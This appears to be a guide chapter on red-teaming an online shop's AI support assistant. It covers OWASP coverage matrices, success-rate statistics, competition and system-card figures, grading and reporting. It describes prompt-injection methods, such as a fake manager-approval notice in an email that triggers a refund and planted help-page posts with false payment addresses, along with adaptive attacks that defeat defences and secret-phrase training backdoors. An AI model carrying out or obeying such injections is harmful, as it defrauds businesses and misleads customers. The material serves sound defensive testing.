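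The 37% is more informative than the 10 of 10, but it can also mislead. Suppose she replaced three of her console tests (injection, misinformation and hidden context) with an injection through a help-page post, a false refund through a delivery note and a false refund through a case summary. She would still have tried 14 cells and touched all ten categories, so the figure would stay at 37%, even though the test would now reach every entry point. The figure also doesn't show how thoroughly she tested each cell, because a cell counts as tried whether she made one clumsy attempt or fifty good ones.

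The percentage also depends on who decides what is relevant. If the consultant declared the delivery notes and case summaries out of scope, 12 cells would disappear and her coverage would rise to 14 of 26, or 54%, without any extra tests. The shop should therefore agree on the matrix before testing begins, and anyone who later removes a cell should give a reason. OWASP asks for minimum coverage criteria in advance, including how deeply to test each layer, and treats an untested area as a finding to report.

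Filling the matrix properly takes more than five days. Five techniques in each of the 38 cells would make 190 test cases. The shop's two hired testers have four weeks with the copy of the assistant, which gives them about 240 hours if each tests for six hours a day. If each test case takes three hours to prepare, run and check, they can complete 80. They could start with one test case in every cell and use the other 42 in cells where an attack would move money or expose an address.

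### What nobody can test by sending inputs

For the two supplier cells she tried, the consultant read documents and made no attacks. Reading documents is the only sensible method for several categories, and for others it is much quicker than attacking.

Some risks are easier to check by reading settings than by attacking the model. For example, the shop fears that its refund tool can also cancel orders. A tester could spend a day trying to persuade the model to cancel one, but even 200 failed attempts wouldn't prove that the tool can't do it. An engineer can find out in ten minutes by reading the tool's permissions. Similarly, somebody can check the spending limit in the shop's account with the model's supplier.

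Poisoned training data is the extreme case. Someone could train a model to approve any refund when given a secret four-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁴ such phrases, or 10 million billion, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. A clue may narrow the search, but ordinary test questions will almost certainly miss the phrase. The shop can ask its supplier where the training data came from and who could change it. If it doesn't get a full answer, it should record the question as open rather than passed.

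| Category | What inputs can show | What somebody has to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency | Whether an attack makes the model misuse a tool | Every permission the tools hold, including unused ones |
| Supply Chain | Whether a new model version behaves differently | Who publishes each package and connector, and what it sends out |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Whether a planted help-page post changes answers | Where the training data came from |
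| Unbounded Consumption | What one expensive e-mail costs | Spending caps, retry limits and alerts |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Whether a search brings up someone else's file | Who may read the index and its backups |

Sending inputs to the application is a better way to test the other five categories, although inspection helps there too. For example, reading the system prompt is the fastest way to find out whether it contains a password.

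An intermediate method is to test a component directly, without the model. A tester can send the payment system a refund request for €101, or one for a stranger's order, as though the model had made it. OWASP recommends this because a rule that exists only in the system prompt gives no protection once an injection succeeds. For the same reason, a tester can query the search index as different users and check which passages come back. If a stranger's file is among them, the test has failed, even if the model would decline to quote from it.

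Before trying any attacks, the team should confirm that the controls work in normal use. If the €100 refund limit has been switched off by mistake, a tester who gets a €101 refund may think she has found an attack when she has found a disabled control. The team should also send legitimate requests through the same system, because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass most security tests but be useless to the shop.

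### Testing the whole system

A matrix divides the application into parts, but attackers don't have to keep to those divisions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an example from Microsoft's own work, in which the red team examined an AI service that processed videos. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software, and an attacker could upload a specially made video to reach the company's internal resources. Someone who tested only the language model, however thoroughly, would have missed this conventional software flaw.

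In the other example, the testers chained several attacks. They first used prompts in languages that are rare in training data to discover the names of internal functions. An indirect injection then got the model to write a script that called those functions, and running the script extracted users' private data. In OWASP's terms, the chain involves hidden context exposure, prompt injection, improper output handling and sensitive information disclosure. A team that tested each category separately might have rated the first step as minor, since function names are of little value on their own, and never tried the rest.

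Microsoft's testers conclude that attackers often succeed with simple methods aimed at a system's weak points and seldom need the mathematical attacks on models that fill much of the research literature. That fits the shop, where the thief wants €100 and has no access to the model's internal numbers. However, the evidence comes from one company's products and testers, and people who test whole systems will naturally find system flaws.

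The plan should therefore reserve some time for attacks that pursue a goal by any permitted route. OWASP's chapter calls this goal-level red teaming and recommends it alongside tests of single inputs. If the shop's testers reserve a quarter of their 240 hours for it, they can still run 60 test cases, enough for one in every cell and 22 more. They might use the reserved hours to get a false approval into a case summary through a delivery note, wait for the customer's next e-mail, and see whether an employee approves the refund because the summary looks official.

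They should also attack the application through its normal interface, with its filters switched on. Sauter recommends red teaming after the developers have built the filters, so that the testers spend their time on attacks that get past the filters. But filters can hide a weak model, so the shop could do a few runs with them off to see how much depends on them.

Planted documents need the same care. OWASP's chapter advises testers to add a hostile document through the real route and check that the search returns it before testing whether the model obeys it. If the post never appears in the search results, the shop has learned about its search engine but not its model. A tester who pastes the post straight into the prompt skips the search and learns only about the model.

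### OWASP's guide, manual and list of tests

OWASP has published procedures for this work as well as lists of risks. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (January 2025) divides testing into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. Promptfoo calls infrastructure assessment "system evaluation", and its summary gives a fair idea of what each area covers.

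In the shop, a model test would send questions directly to the rented model, bypassing the rest of the application. An implementation test would attack the filters, the help search and the rules on who can see which order. A system test would examine the connectors, the suppliers and the limits on spending. A runtime test would examine the assistant in use, including whether employees trust its summaries too much. The consultant's five-day test would be incomplete under this scheme, because she never examined how employees behave.

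OWASP advises readers of the guide to identify the threats most relevant to their own use before they turn to its test categories. The operator of a public chatbot, for example, might concentrate on prompt injection, and a company with valuable secrets on leaks. The shop's assistant answers the public and reads customers' addresses, so it can't choose just one. But it can put model testing last, since it is unable to repair a model it rents. (Before it signs the contract, model tests are worth more, because it can still pick another supplier.)

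OWASP's newer document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026, organises an engagement into eight consecutive phases. The guide's areas are parts of an application rather than stages of work, so a team can use both. The right-hand column applies the phases to the shop.

| Phase | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Planning | Choose the team, the objectives and the rules of engagement |
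| Reconnaissance | Learn what a stranger can find out about the assistant and its model |
| Attack surface mapping | List entry points and boundaries, then fill in the matrix |
| Exploitation | Run the test cases |
| Persistence | See whether a false approval survives in a case summary |
| Impact assessment | Work out how much money or data an attacker could get |
| Reporting | Describe the findings so that others can repeat them |
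| Remediation | Repair the flaws and keep the attacks as future tests |

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July. In that draft, testers first used the catalogues of threats in the third phase, when they applied them to a finished map of the application to produce a test plan. This order is sensible because a team that starts with the Top 10 will tend to look for those ten things. No catalogue mentions delivery notes, so the team may not notice that the delivery note is an entry point.

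The separate phase for persistence is also useful, because a tester who resets the assistant after every attempt to keep the experiments tidy would never see the false approval come back a month later. For this phase, the shop needs to leave a copy of the assistant running with its memory intact.

A third OWASP project, the *OWASP AI Testing Guide*, comes closer to a list of things to do. It has 32 named tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for data. The tests are narrower than the Top 10's categories. Direct and indirect prompt injection have separate tests, for instance, so a team working through the list would notice if it had tried only one. The shop still has to add help-page posts and refunds to "Testing for Indirect Prompt Injection" itself, because the test doesn't mention them. It can also drop several of the 32 tests, such as the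 one for theft of a model during development, because it doesn't develop any models.

Inspectors can use AISVS, OWASP's verification standard for AI, for the parts of the plan that need inspection. OWASP does not change a numbered release after publishing it. It puts all later changes in a new release, so "AISVS 1.0" in a report always refers to the same text.

### What a tool's OWASP label means

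Many teams will run a tool that sorts its results by OWASP category, rather than build a matrix by hand, and will then copy the categories into their report. The value of these results depends on which tests the tool's makers chose for each category.

Promptfoo makes this fairly easy to check. Its tests come from plugins, each of which generates hostile inputs for one kind of problem, and it had 157 of them when it compiled its list. A user who enters a short code for an OWASP category gets a ready-made selection. Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains the selections, using the 2025 numbers:

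| Label (2025 edition) | Plugins or groups listed | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 5 | Leaks of personal data by several routes |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | Harmful content, false claims, acceptance of users' errors |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | 5 | Exceeding a role, changing task, imitating others, accepting users' errors |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | 1 | Extraction of the system prompt |
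| LLM09 Misinformation | 2 | False claims, acceptance of users' errors |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | 1 | Endless repetition |

Both plugins listed under misinformation are also listed under poisoning. One of them, which tests whether the model accepts a user's mistaken assumption, is also listed under excessive agency. One bad answer might therefore be counted as a failure in three of the ten categories.

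Promptfoo acknowledges that the poisoning tests have limits and says they can help detect the effects of poisoned data, such as odd or biased answers. They would not find the four-word phrase, and the owner could not learn that from a green mark beside "Data and Model Poisoning". For supply chain risks, Promptfoo suggests comparing model versions and scanning model files for malicious code. The comparison would help the shop when its supplier replaces the model, but the shop has no model file to scan. Neither method would reveal a mail connector that secretly copies every reply.

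Promptfoo's example test for unbounded consumption has a different weakness, because it checks only the length of the answer. The tester asks the model to repeat a word forever, and the model passes if its answer is shorter than 1,000 characters. The shop's assistant could pass with a two-line reply after spending €1 on searches and retries.

Some of the most relevant tests may have no OWASP label. Promptfoo has an order fraud plugin that covers the abuse of refund policies the shop fears. Promptfoo's guide does not list this plugin under any OWASP category, so a shop that asked only for the OWASP selections could miss it. Users also set the number of tests, so the same label can represent different amounts of testing. Sauter's example requests ten tests of a custom policy, but another user could request only one.

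In garak, the free scanner mentioned earlier, each probe (a group of tests for one weakness) has category tags in its code, according to *garak* by AVID, an organisation that catalogues AI failures. AVID's example is a probe that checks whether a model will reproduce the signature of EICAR, a harmless file used to test antivirus software. The probe has two tags from AVID's own classification. A tag records a developer's opinion about where a probe belongs, and nobody has to show that the probes with a given tag cover the whole category.

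NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, for a product built on garak, describes one setting for choosing probes by tag and another for the classification used in the report. Its example selects two probes and generates seven answers to each prompt. If a report from such a run groups results by category, a reader could see a category heading with only one probe under it. garak focuses on making a model or dialogue system fail, and it evaluates the text that comes back. The shop would have to connect garak to the payment log to distinguish a promised refund from a paid one.

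Microsoft's red team built the tool PyRIT because it had too many products to test entirely by hand. PyRIT supplies prompts, ways of disguising them, automated attack strategies and methods of scoring the answers, which the tester combines for a goal of her own. Because she sets the goal and knows what the test did, she is the right person to decide which OWASP category the test belongs to, and she should record the category and its year herself. The label's accuracy will depend on her judgement.

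The year matters because tools don't adopt a new edition the day OWASP publishes it. On 8 September 2026, five weeks after the new list came out, Promptfoo's guide still presented the 2025 list as current, so its LLM06 code selected tests of excessive agency. A manager at the shop using the 2026 list would take "LLM06: passed" to mean that tests of unbounded consumption had passed, and might decide that the shop didn't need a spending cap.

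It is safer not to assume which edition of the OWASP Top 10 garak uses. A user of any tool can check its edition by looking up the number it gives to excessive agency or improper output handling, since both have had a different number in every edition. If a tool's labels are old, the shop can keep the results and update the category numbers, as long as it also checks whether OWASP has widened the category since.

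## Running the attacks, measuring success and reporting it

A tester posts a hostile notice under the shop's help page on damaged goods and then writes to the assistant as an ordinary customer. The reply is correct and contains no false payment address. She can't yet conclude that the attack doesn't work, because the model normally picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the same notice and question might give a later customer the false address.

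### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 2% per attempt, a single try will almost always fail, but a thief can send 100 e-mails for almost nothing, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

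A tester who has seen only failures wants to know how high the success rate could still be. If it were 1%, she would see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the success rate could therefore still be about 1% after 300 failures. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after *n* attempts without a success, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

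| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The rule is slightly too high for small numbers, so the first two rows use the exact calculation.)

The test case for the help-page post allowed 20 requests. If all 20 fail, the attack could still work 14% of the time. At that rate, if five customers asked about damaged goods, it would be more likely than not that at least one of them got the false address. A program can send the same question 300 times overnight, which would cost the shop €15 if each request costs 5 cents. The shop could make 20 attempts for every test case and go on to 300 for those where a successful attack would move money or expose an address.

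### When attempts are not independent

In two published tests, success rates rose more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, attacked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. The technology news site VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Attacks on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, compared with the formula's prediction of practically 100%.

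The likely reason is that success rates differ widely between test cases, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the shop's testers have 100 test cases, of which ten succeed on 20% of attempts and the other 90 never succeed. The average is 2%, as in the example above. But after 100 attempts at each case, the testers will have succeeded on ten cases, rather than the 87 they would expect if every case had a 2% success rate.

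Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a real model in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 models under 49 settings, some of which made the model's choice of words more random. About 20% of single responses were harmful at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose considerably with the randomness, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average alone would not show this, so the shop's testers should report the number of successes and attempts for each test case.

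An attacker who learns from failure causes an error in the other direction. After a refusal, a thief reads the assistant's reply and changes his next e-mail, so his chance of success may rise with each attempt. The rule of three applies only to the exact attack that the testers repeated, so 300 failures with one wording are weak evidence that a new wording will fail. If the application's settings make the model give the same answer every time, 300 identical runs count as one attempt.

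### What the success rate divides

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the attack success rate as a standard metric throughout the literature. However, people calculate it with different denominators. Two public competitions run by Gray Swan show how much the choice of denominator matters.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the larger competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models for a share of $171,800 in prize money. The organisers prepared 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In each one, attackers tried to make the agent break a rule, such as a ban on showing one patient's records to another patient. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately and could revise their attacks. They made about 1.8 million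 attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke every type of rule at least once.

The competition's published success rate of 12.7% is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. The rate per attempt is only 3.4% (62,000 out of 1.8 million). Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so the consultant who tested the shop's assistant through the console and by e-mail, but put nothing in the help pages, may have missed attacks that would succeed.

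The later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on indirect injection. Staff of the British and American government institutes for AI security and of several model developers co-wrote the paper. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. In the shop, this would mean that the assistant paid a false refund and then wrote the employee an ordinary summary.

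Overall, 3.2% of attempts in this competition succeeded. Participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judgement, and they made only 67,634 submissions. The success rate among those submissions was 12.8%. Both denominators are valid, but a reader who compared 12.8% from this competition with 3.4% from the other would think that agents had become far easier to attack.

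Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published study that compared two ways of jailbreaking a Llama 2 model and found success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second had one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time, so the study doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and got a harmful answer at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries, although different graders produced the two figures.

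### Fixed attacks, automated attackers and people

The shop can attack its assistant using a stored set of attacks, a program that writes new ones, or human testers. A stored set takes few resources to run and gives every version of the assistant the same test, but its attacks stay the same while the defence changes.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had let through almost none of the attacks their designers tried. When the researchers used methods that could adapt to each defence, the attack success rate was above 90% for most of them.

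For prompt injection in agents, they mainly used an automated search. A language model writes candidate attacks, the program runs them on the target, and another model scores each result from 1 to 10. The search develops the best candidates further and stops after 800 queries. The researchers ran it on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents with simulated e-mail, chat and travel tools. These are some of the results:

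| Model and defence | Stock attack | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. PIGuard is a classifier that checks incoming text for injections. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call, since an injection must have caused it. The last column covers only the scenarios that the search broke.

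Someone who had tested MELON only with the stock attack would have reported a perfect defence. But the comparison slightly exaggerates the value of adapting, because the stock attack is a single template and the search could try up to 800 texts. Some of the gap would probably remain if the program had tried 800 different stock attacks, but nobody measured that. The difference in the number of attempts hardly matters for the shop, because a thief can also try more than once.

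The attacker's knowledge also affects the result. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without details of how the defence worked and in 95% with them. Nasr and colleagues think testers should assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, as is normal in security, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail as soon as somebody publishes it. The stranger in the shop example knows less than that, so the shop needs success rates for both informed and uninformed attackers.

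The study leaves out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers explain that such designs suit only some tasks. The results are strong evidence against defences that depend on a model or a filter recognising an attack. Because of this omission, they don't show that every defence fails, although people sometimes cite them that way.

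The study also included a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So a company that hires one good tester shouldn't expect the 100% that the whole group achieved.

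Success rates from competitions can also be hard to compare. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded when the model had no defence and 23.8% when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. The two versions probably faced different attackers, because people chose which challenges to work on and for how long. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to fool. The shop can avoid this problem by giving the same testers the same number of attempts with each version and varying which version they attack first.

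### Attacks that an AI carries out

The October 2026 study in OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compares people who direct an AI with AI agents that attack on their own. Its results can't be compared with the success rates above, because here the AI is the attacker and the targets are live computer systems, not language models. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation v1.0* (2025) describes an earlier phase, which used GPT-4o and Claude for five hacking tasks on a deliberately insecure practice website.

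OWASP found that the autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while attacks directed by humans could be quieter. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attack requires, but neither removed the need for it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) similarly found that fully autonomous teams were only as good as their knowledge of the field. One human team that gave its AI only the original task description did no better than the autonomous teams.

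The noise matters during the shop's two weeks of unannounced testing. If an agent sends the live assistant hundreds of similar e-mails, the support staff may notice within an hour, and the shop would learn little about whether they would notice a careful thief. Human testers should therefore carry out that part of the test. The noise is harmless on the copy, where nobody is trying to detect anything, and an agent can try variations there on whatever the human testers find.

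### The figures in system cards

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The shop will probably see these results when it chooses a supplier. The results have improved quickly, but each one depends on the attacker and the kind of application used in the test.

| Model | Target and attacker | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
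| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a computer screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, adaptive automated attacker | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |

The last two rows are comparable because they use the same benchmark and number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses the same chart, which puts Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts. The chart comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in publishing it, but a tenfold difference on the same test is hard to dismiss.

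The two single-attempt figures for Opus 4.8 are not comparable. The adaptive attacker succeeded 14 times as often as the benchmark attacks. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 7.03% success rate to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 on the computer screen, they reduced the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A buyer therefore also needs to know whether a figure includes safeguards and whether the shop would get them with the model it rents.

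News reports often omit this information. The Decoder presents the 2025 results for Opus 4.5 as a benchmark of very strong attacks, while VentureBeat attributes the same three percentages to an adaptive attacker in coding environments. VentureBeat also notes that Anthropic reports campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI measures jailbreak resistance differently. Readers therefore can't rank the two companies by comparing their system cards.

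According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.3% on the attack success rate. That limit applies only to scenarios like those Anthropic used. The shop's assistant has different tools and runs in the shop's own software, so it would need its own test.

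Fixed benchmarks also become less informative over time. The 2025 competition produced a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks, and most models at the time broke nearly every type of rule within ten attempts. But *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, reports that single attempts on this benchmark succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview only 0.1% of the time, and that the rate was hardly higher after a hundred attempts. The model may be much more secure, or it may have become good at resisting a kind of attack that was familiar by then. After the later competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had succeeded against their models so that they could improve the models. This is useful for security, but it makes a low score on similar attacks harder to interpret. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter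 with new scenarios.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures by OpenAI's models when attackers typed their instructions into the chat, and more when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. This agrees with the results of the 2025 competition. Attacks through tools and outside content matter most to the shop.

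### Deciding whether an attack worked

All these percentages depend on a person or program deciding which attempts succeeded. For a false refund, a tester can check the payment log. Dziemian and colleagues used a similar check in 39 of their 41 scenarios, with a program comparing the agent's actions to the harmful action the attacker was supposed to cause.

Some successes leave no such record. Testers have to interpret the assistant's reply to find out whether it promised a customer €900, and they usually use another language model as the grader. When successes are rare, the grader's false positives can easily outnumber them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks on the shop really work. The grader correctly flags 18 of them, but it also wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the other 980. It therefore reports 67 successes, or 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%.

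Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A grader can also make two equally secure systems look different. In one of their examples, the true attack success rate is 50% for both systems, and the grader grades 80% of each system's responses correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. If the shop changed its model and the success rate fell from 6% to 4%, it would have to check that the drop wasn't just due to the new model's style being easier to grade.

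An automated attacker can also learn to exploit a grader. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. That score did not measure how well the defence worked, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

The 2025 competition let participants appeal to human experts when they disagreed with the automated judge. Appeals correct only the successes that the judge missed, because participants have no reason to contest a success they were wrongly given. The shop's testers should therefore read every reply that the grader counted as a success and a random sample of the rest. If they read 200 supposed failures and find no missed successes, they can estimate by the rule of three that at most about 1.5% of all the replies graded as failures were actually successes.

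Before the test, the owner also has to define what counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activity and considered only one a clear violation. In the shop, the testers might count it as a success when the assistant offers an angry customer a €5 voucher, but that isn't a security failure if employees do the same every day.

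### What a report must contain

Suppose two online shops use similar AI assistants, and a large business customer asks both for evidence of security testing. Each sends a report that begins "tested against the OWASP Top 10".

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| System | "AI support assistant" | Model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters, with the date |
| Catalogue | "OWASP Top 10" | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition |
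| Cells tried | "10 of 10 categories" | Of 38 agreed cells, 35 attacked, 2 inspected and 1 untried |
| Attempts | 500 prompts, once each | 58 attack test cases, 20 attempts each |
| Attacker's knowledge | Not stated | Public information for ten working days, then the system prompt and list of tools |
| Judging | Not stated | Payment log and planted addresses; an automated grader for written promises, with a sample checked by hand |
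| Findings | No failures | Two attacks worked, in 3 and 1 of 20 attempts |
| Omissions | None listed | Effects of a new model version; the supplier did not fully explain its training data; no attacks at weekends |

The cells are those of the matrix of categories and entry points that the shop agreed on before the test.

Report A is less informative than it first looks. It claims to cover all ten categories, and none of its 500 prompts succeeded. By the rule of three, that would put the success rate below about 0.6%, if the prompts were repeated attempts at much the same attack. But the customer can't tell whether any of the prompts arrived through a help-page post or a delivery note, or whether the assistant could pay refunds during the test. If the tester typed all 500 into a chat window, the 0.6% doesn't apply to the thief who posts under a help page. Without the edition of the OWASP list,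 the customer also can't be sure which risk "LLM06: passed" refers to.

With Report B, the customer can ask whether the shop has repaired the two flaws and whether the attacks still work. She can also see the limits of the test. Each attack that failed in all 20 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 14%. The attack that succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts has a measured rate of 15%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so the results don't show that it works more often than the attack that succeeded once.

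The shop should keep the full logs behind the report so that somebody can later apply a stricter definition of success or count sessions instead of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because earlier researchers had not recorded enough detail for anyone to recalculate the results. The customer doesn't need the text of the attacks that worked, and the shop has good reason to withhold that text until it has fixed the flaws. It can give her each attack's class, route, effect and success rate instead.

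Report B puts its company at a commercial disadvantage. A customer who reads only the findings will see two failures in Report B and none in the other report, and may choose the company that tested less.

### The charge of security theatre

Critics made a similar complaint in the early days of AI red teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued that companies and governments were offering red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI, although nobody had settled what it involved. They wrote that this "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them.

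Researchers examined six exercises held by 2023, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat and the public event at DEF CON. The exercises had different goals, attackers and methods, and there was no standard for reporting them. Only half made examples of the harmful behaviour public. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what a team of experts had cost. In one exercise, people with limited time kept returning to a kind of harm that was easy to produce, so the large number of successful attacks provided little information about the harder kinds.

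Feffer and colleagues weren't against red teaming, and they proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test. Many cover details that Report A leaves out, such as the model version, the safeguards in place and the attackers' access. Others go further than Report B, covering whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary, what level of risk the owner will accept, and who is responsible for the repairs.

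Reporting has improved since then, at least among the largest developers. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic separates results by type of application, number of attempts and use of safeguards. None of the figures from the 2023 exercises would have let a reader do this for prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues state exactly what their attackers could see and how a program judged success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in the alignment part of its change log, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

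The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's government institute for AI safety (AISI Japan), treats record-keeping during the attacks as a separate step and includes examples of the documents a team should produce. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* initiative has published criteria for judging companies that sell red teaming, which the shop could use before it hires its two testers.

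None of this requires a company to report in a particular way. VentureBeat wrote that other developers didn't break down their results as Anthropic did in the Opus 4.8 system card, and in January 2026 Chouldechova and colleagues still found that published studies often failed to define their success rates clearly. The better reports are also mostly about models, and a system card can't show whether a shop gave its refund tool too many permissions. For an ordinary application, "tested against the OWASP Top 10" can still mean as little as it does in Report A, and customers won't know unless they ask for details.

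## What the blue team does with the findings

The more successful of the two attacks in the shop's report was an e-mail. A tester bought a €90 coffee machine, received it undamaged and asked for a refund without claiming any fault. Below the request, he added a fake notice from the shop that a manager had approved the refund. In 3 of 20 attempts, the assistant called the refund tool and the payment system paid. The blue team now has to find out why and stop it from happening again.

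### Reproducing the attack and rating its severity

An engineer first repeats the attack on the copy of the assistant, using the model version, system prompt and help pages recorded in the tester's log. One repeat isn't enough, because an attack with a 15% success rate would still fail 20 times in a row about 4% of the time.

She should also send the same request without the false notice. If the assistant gives anyone who asks a refund for an undamaged coffee machine, the problem is how the model applies the returns policy, and a defence against injection wouldn't help. Suppose the plain request gets no refunds in 100 attempts and the request with the notice gets 14. If she then rewords the notice in five ways and four of them also work, the shop has to defend against the technique, because blocking one phrase won't be enough.

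The thief can write about the same order as often as he likes. If the attempts are independent, ten e-mails give him about an 80% chance of getting the refund and keeping the coffee machine.

Larger organisations often want a standard score as well. The usual one for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and adds points for what an agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March. Its formula is

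AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*.

*F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy and lasting memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak defences or none, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

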